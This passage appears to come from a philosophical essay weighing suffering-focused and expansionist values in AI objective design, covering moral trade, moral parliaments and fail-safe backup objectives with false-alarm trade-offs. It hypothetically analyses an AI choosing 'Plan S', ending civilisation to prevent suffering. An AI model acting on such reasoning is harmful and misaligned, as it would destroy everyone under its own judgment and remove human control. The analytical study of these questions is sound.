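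If an AI were powerful enough to carry out Plan S reliably, the point about violence would be weaker, but the preference for turning misery into something better would be just as strong. A designer can use that preference by giving the AI constructive ways to reduce the risk of a near miss. An AI that gives lexical priority to avoiding extreme disvalue would choose these only if they reduced the risk at least as much as ending civilisation would.

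Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a strange result in the risk-averse rule. Suppose every civilisation has a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. Humanity can end itself now or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it end a civilisation on another planet too. With a risk function of p², acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting might prevent the other planet from taking the same unacceptable gamble. Waiting scores lower because the option to intervene adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst. Risk aversion can therefore favour acting now even when a desire to prevent suffering would favour waiting.

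### What each side could accept

These values conflict more over how much to give up to avoid near misses than over near misses themselves. Sotala and Gloor distinguish futures that contain astronomical suffering from futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all time. A classical utilitarian might accept the first if the suffering were unavoidable in achieving even more happiness, but would always want to avoid the second. People who care more about improving existing lives than about creating new ones have less reason to accept either. Sotala and Gloor recommend measures that reduce either extinction risk or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other risk, since everyone could support them.

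Gloor makes a stronger claim for fail-safe measures, which are meant to limit suffering if control of an AI fails. He considers them positive or "at worst 'unobjectionable'" on virtually all other value systems. This is plausible for a measure that applies only after a real failure and requires little sacrifice beforehand, but the claim does not hold for every asymmetric objective. If the flourishing future is worth one billion, an expansionist has strong reason to object to an AI that always chooses Plan C.

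Gloor also guesses that a happiness-maximising AI could prevent most of the suffering it causes along the way by giving up perhaps no more than 15 percent of the happiness it would otherwise produce. He suggests it could use algorithms that can't suffer, or run fewer and less detailed simulations of past life. He gives no calculation, and nobody knows how much happiness the AI would lose by using such algorithms. On Bostrom's figures, 15 percent amounts to 1.5 × 10³⁷ lives a century.

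Whether someone should give up some happiness to prevent suffering depends on how much suffering it prevents. If the happy minds are worth 1,000 units and the workers' suffering counts for 100, a traditional utilitarian who gives up 150 units of happiness to remove that suffering loses 50 overall, and would want something in return. Someone who gives suffering twice the weight gains 50 from the same trade.

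Moral trade could provide it. People with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Suppose one group cares only about preventing suffering and controls 20 percent of all resources, which it would leave unused. Expansionists control the rest and would fill it with happy minds, using some workers who suffer. The first group could hand over its share if the expansionists agreed to use only methods that cause no suffering. If those methods reduced the happiness produced by Gloor's 15 percent, the expansionists would end up with 85 percent of the maximum happiness instead of 80. If the first group controlled only 10 percent, the expansionists would do better to refuse.

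In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that trade and compromise, combined with some agreement about values, are a more plausible route to a very good future than everyone coming to share the right values. A minority that cared about doing good might get much of what it wanted by bargaining. But they warn that threats and extortion could cancel the gains from trade or even make the outcome worse than it would be without trade. Suffering reducers would be particularly vulnerable to such threats.

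A moral parliament builds the compromise into the AI's objective. Delegates represent moral views in proportion to each view's support, or to how likely the designer thinks it is to be correct, and they bargain and vote on what the AI should do. The large anti-suffering faction that Baumann suggests would keep its votes however great the upside, but the outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. If 60 of 100 delegates give lexical priority to preventing severe suffering and a simple majority decides, the parliament chooses Plan S.

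Suppose instead that a failure to agree leads to a lottery, with a 60 percent chance of Plan S and a 40 percent chance of Plan A. The lottery carries a four-in-10,000 chance of a near miss, so the majority prefers Plan C. The lottery's expected value is about −244, so the expansionists prefer Plan C as well. Both factions therefore gain by agreeing on Plan C, under which civilisation continues.

This agreement would break down if the flourishing future were worth one billion, because the lottery would then be worth about 396 million to the expansionists. They might still agree to a safer version of Plan A. If it gave up 15 percent of the upside and had a one-in-10,000 chance of a near miss, both factions would prefer it to the lottery. The designer would have to make sure the AI looked for such plans, since a vote on the original four plans would not include them.

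### Whether a backup avoids the conflict

If the AI pursues flourishing until its main objective fails, someone who favours large-scale flourishing loses little by accepting a cautious backup objective. After a real failure, the flourishing future is no longer available, so the backup only replaces a disaster. The remaining conflict is over what triggers the backup, because switching to it on a false alarm would give up a flourishing future that was still possible.

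The test described earlier catches nine in ten dangerous flaws and then switches the AI permanently to Plan C. On plain expected value, it is worth having if it gives false alarms in fewer than about 9 percent of sound cases. Someone who uses a disvalue weight of 10 would accept false alarms in up to about 90 percent of sound cases before preferring Plan C from the start. So people who agree that the AI needs a backup could still disagree sharply about how sensitive its trigger should be.

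The limit becomes much stricter if the flourishing future is worth one billion. The test still prevents about 90 units of expected disvalue, but each false alarm loses about 989 million units of value. An expansionist should therefore reject the backup unless it gives false alarms in fewer than about one in 11 million sound cases. No known test comes close to that rate. If near misses are also a million times worse, the limit returns to about 9 percent, so the disagreement depends partly on whether disasters grow with civilisation.

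The calculation changes if the backup stops the AI only temporarily. If a false alarm stops it for a century before people find the mistake and restart it, the loss is about 99 units instead of 989 million, because a century is one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The backup is then worth having even if it gives false alarms in nine out of ten sound cases. Bostrom's reason for putting safety ahead of speed thus supports a temporary stop, but his concern about permanently lost potential counts against an irreversible one.

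The pause has to be safe as well as reversible. While the AI is off, someone might build a more dangerous one or start a war. If the pause adds one chance in 10,000 that civilisation never resumes its expansion, the expected loss from each false alarm rises by about 99,000 units, and the acceptable rate of false alarms drops to roughly 0.09 percent. Plan S would be the worst backup by this standard, because no one would be left to discover a false alarm.

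Most of the harm from a long pause would fall on people alive today. Bostrom notes that someone who prioritises people who exist now, or will exist anyway, must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that present people die before advanced technology can extend their lives. Nearly everyone now living would die during a century's delay, even though a delay of that length is negligible on the scale of galaxies.
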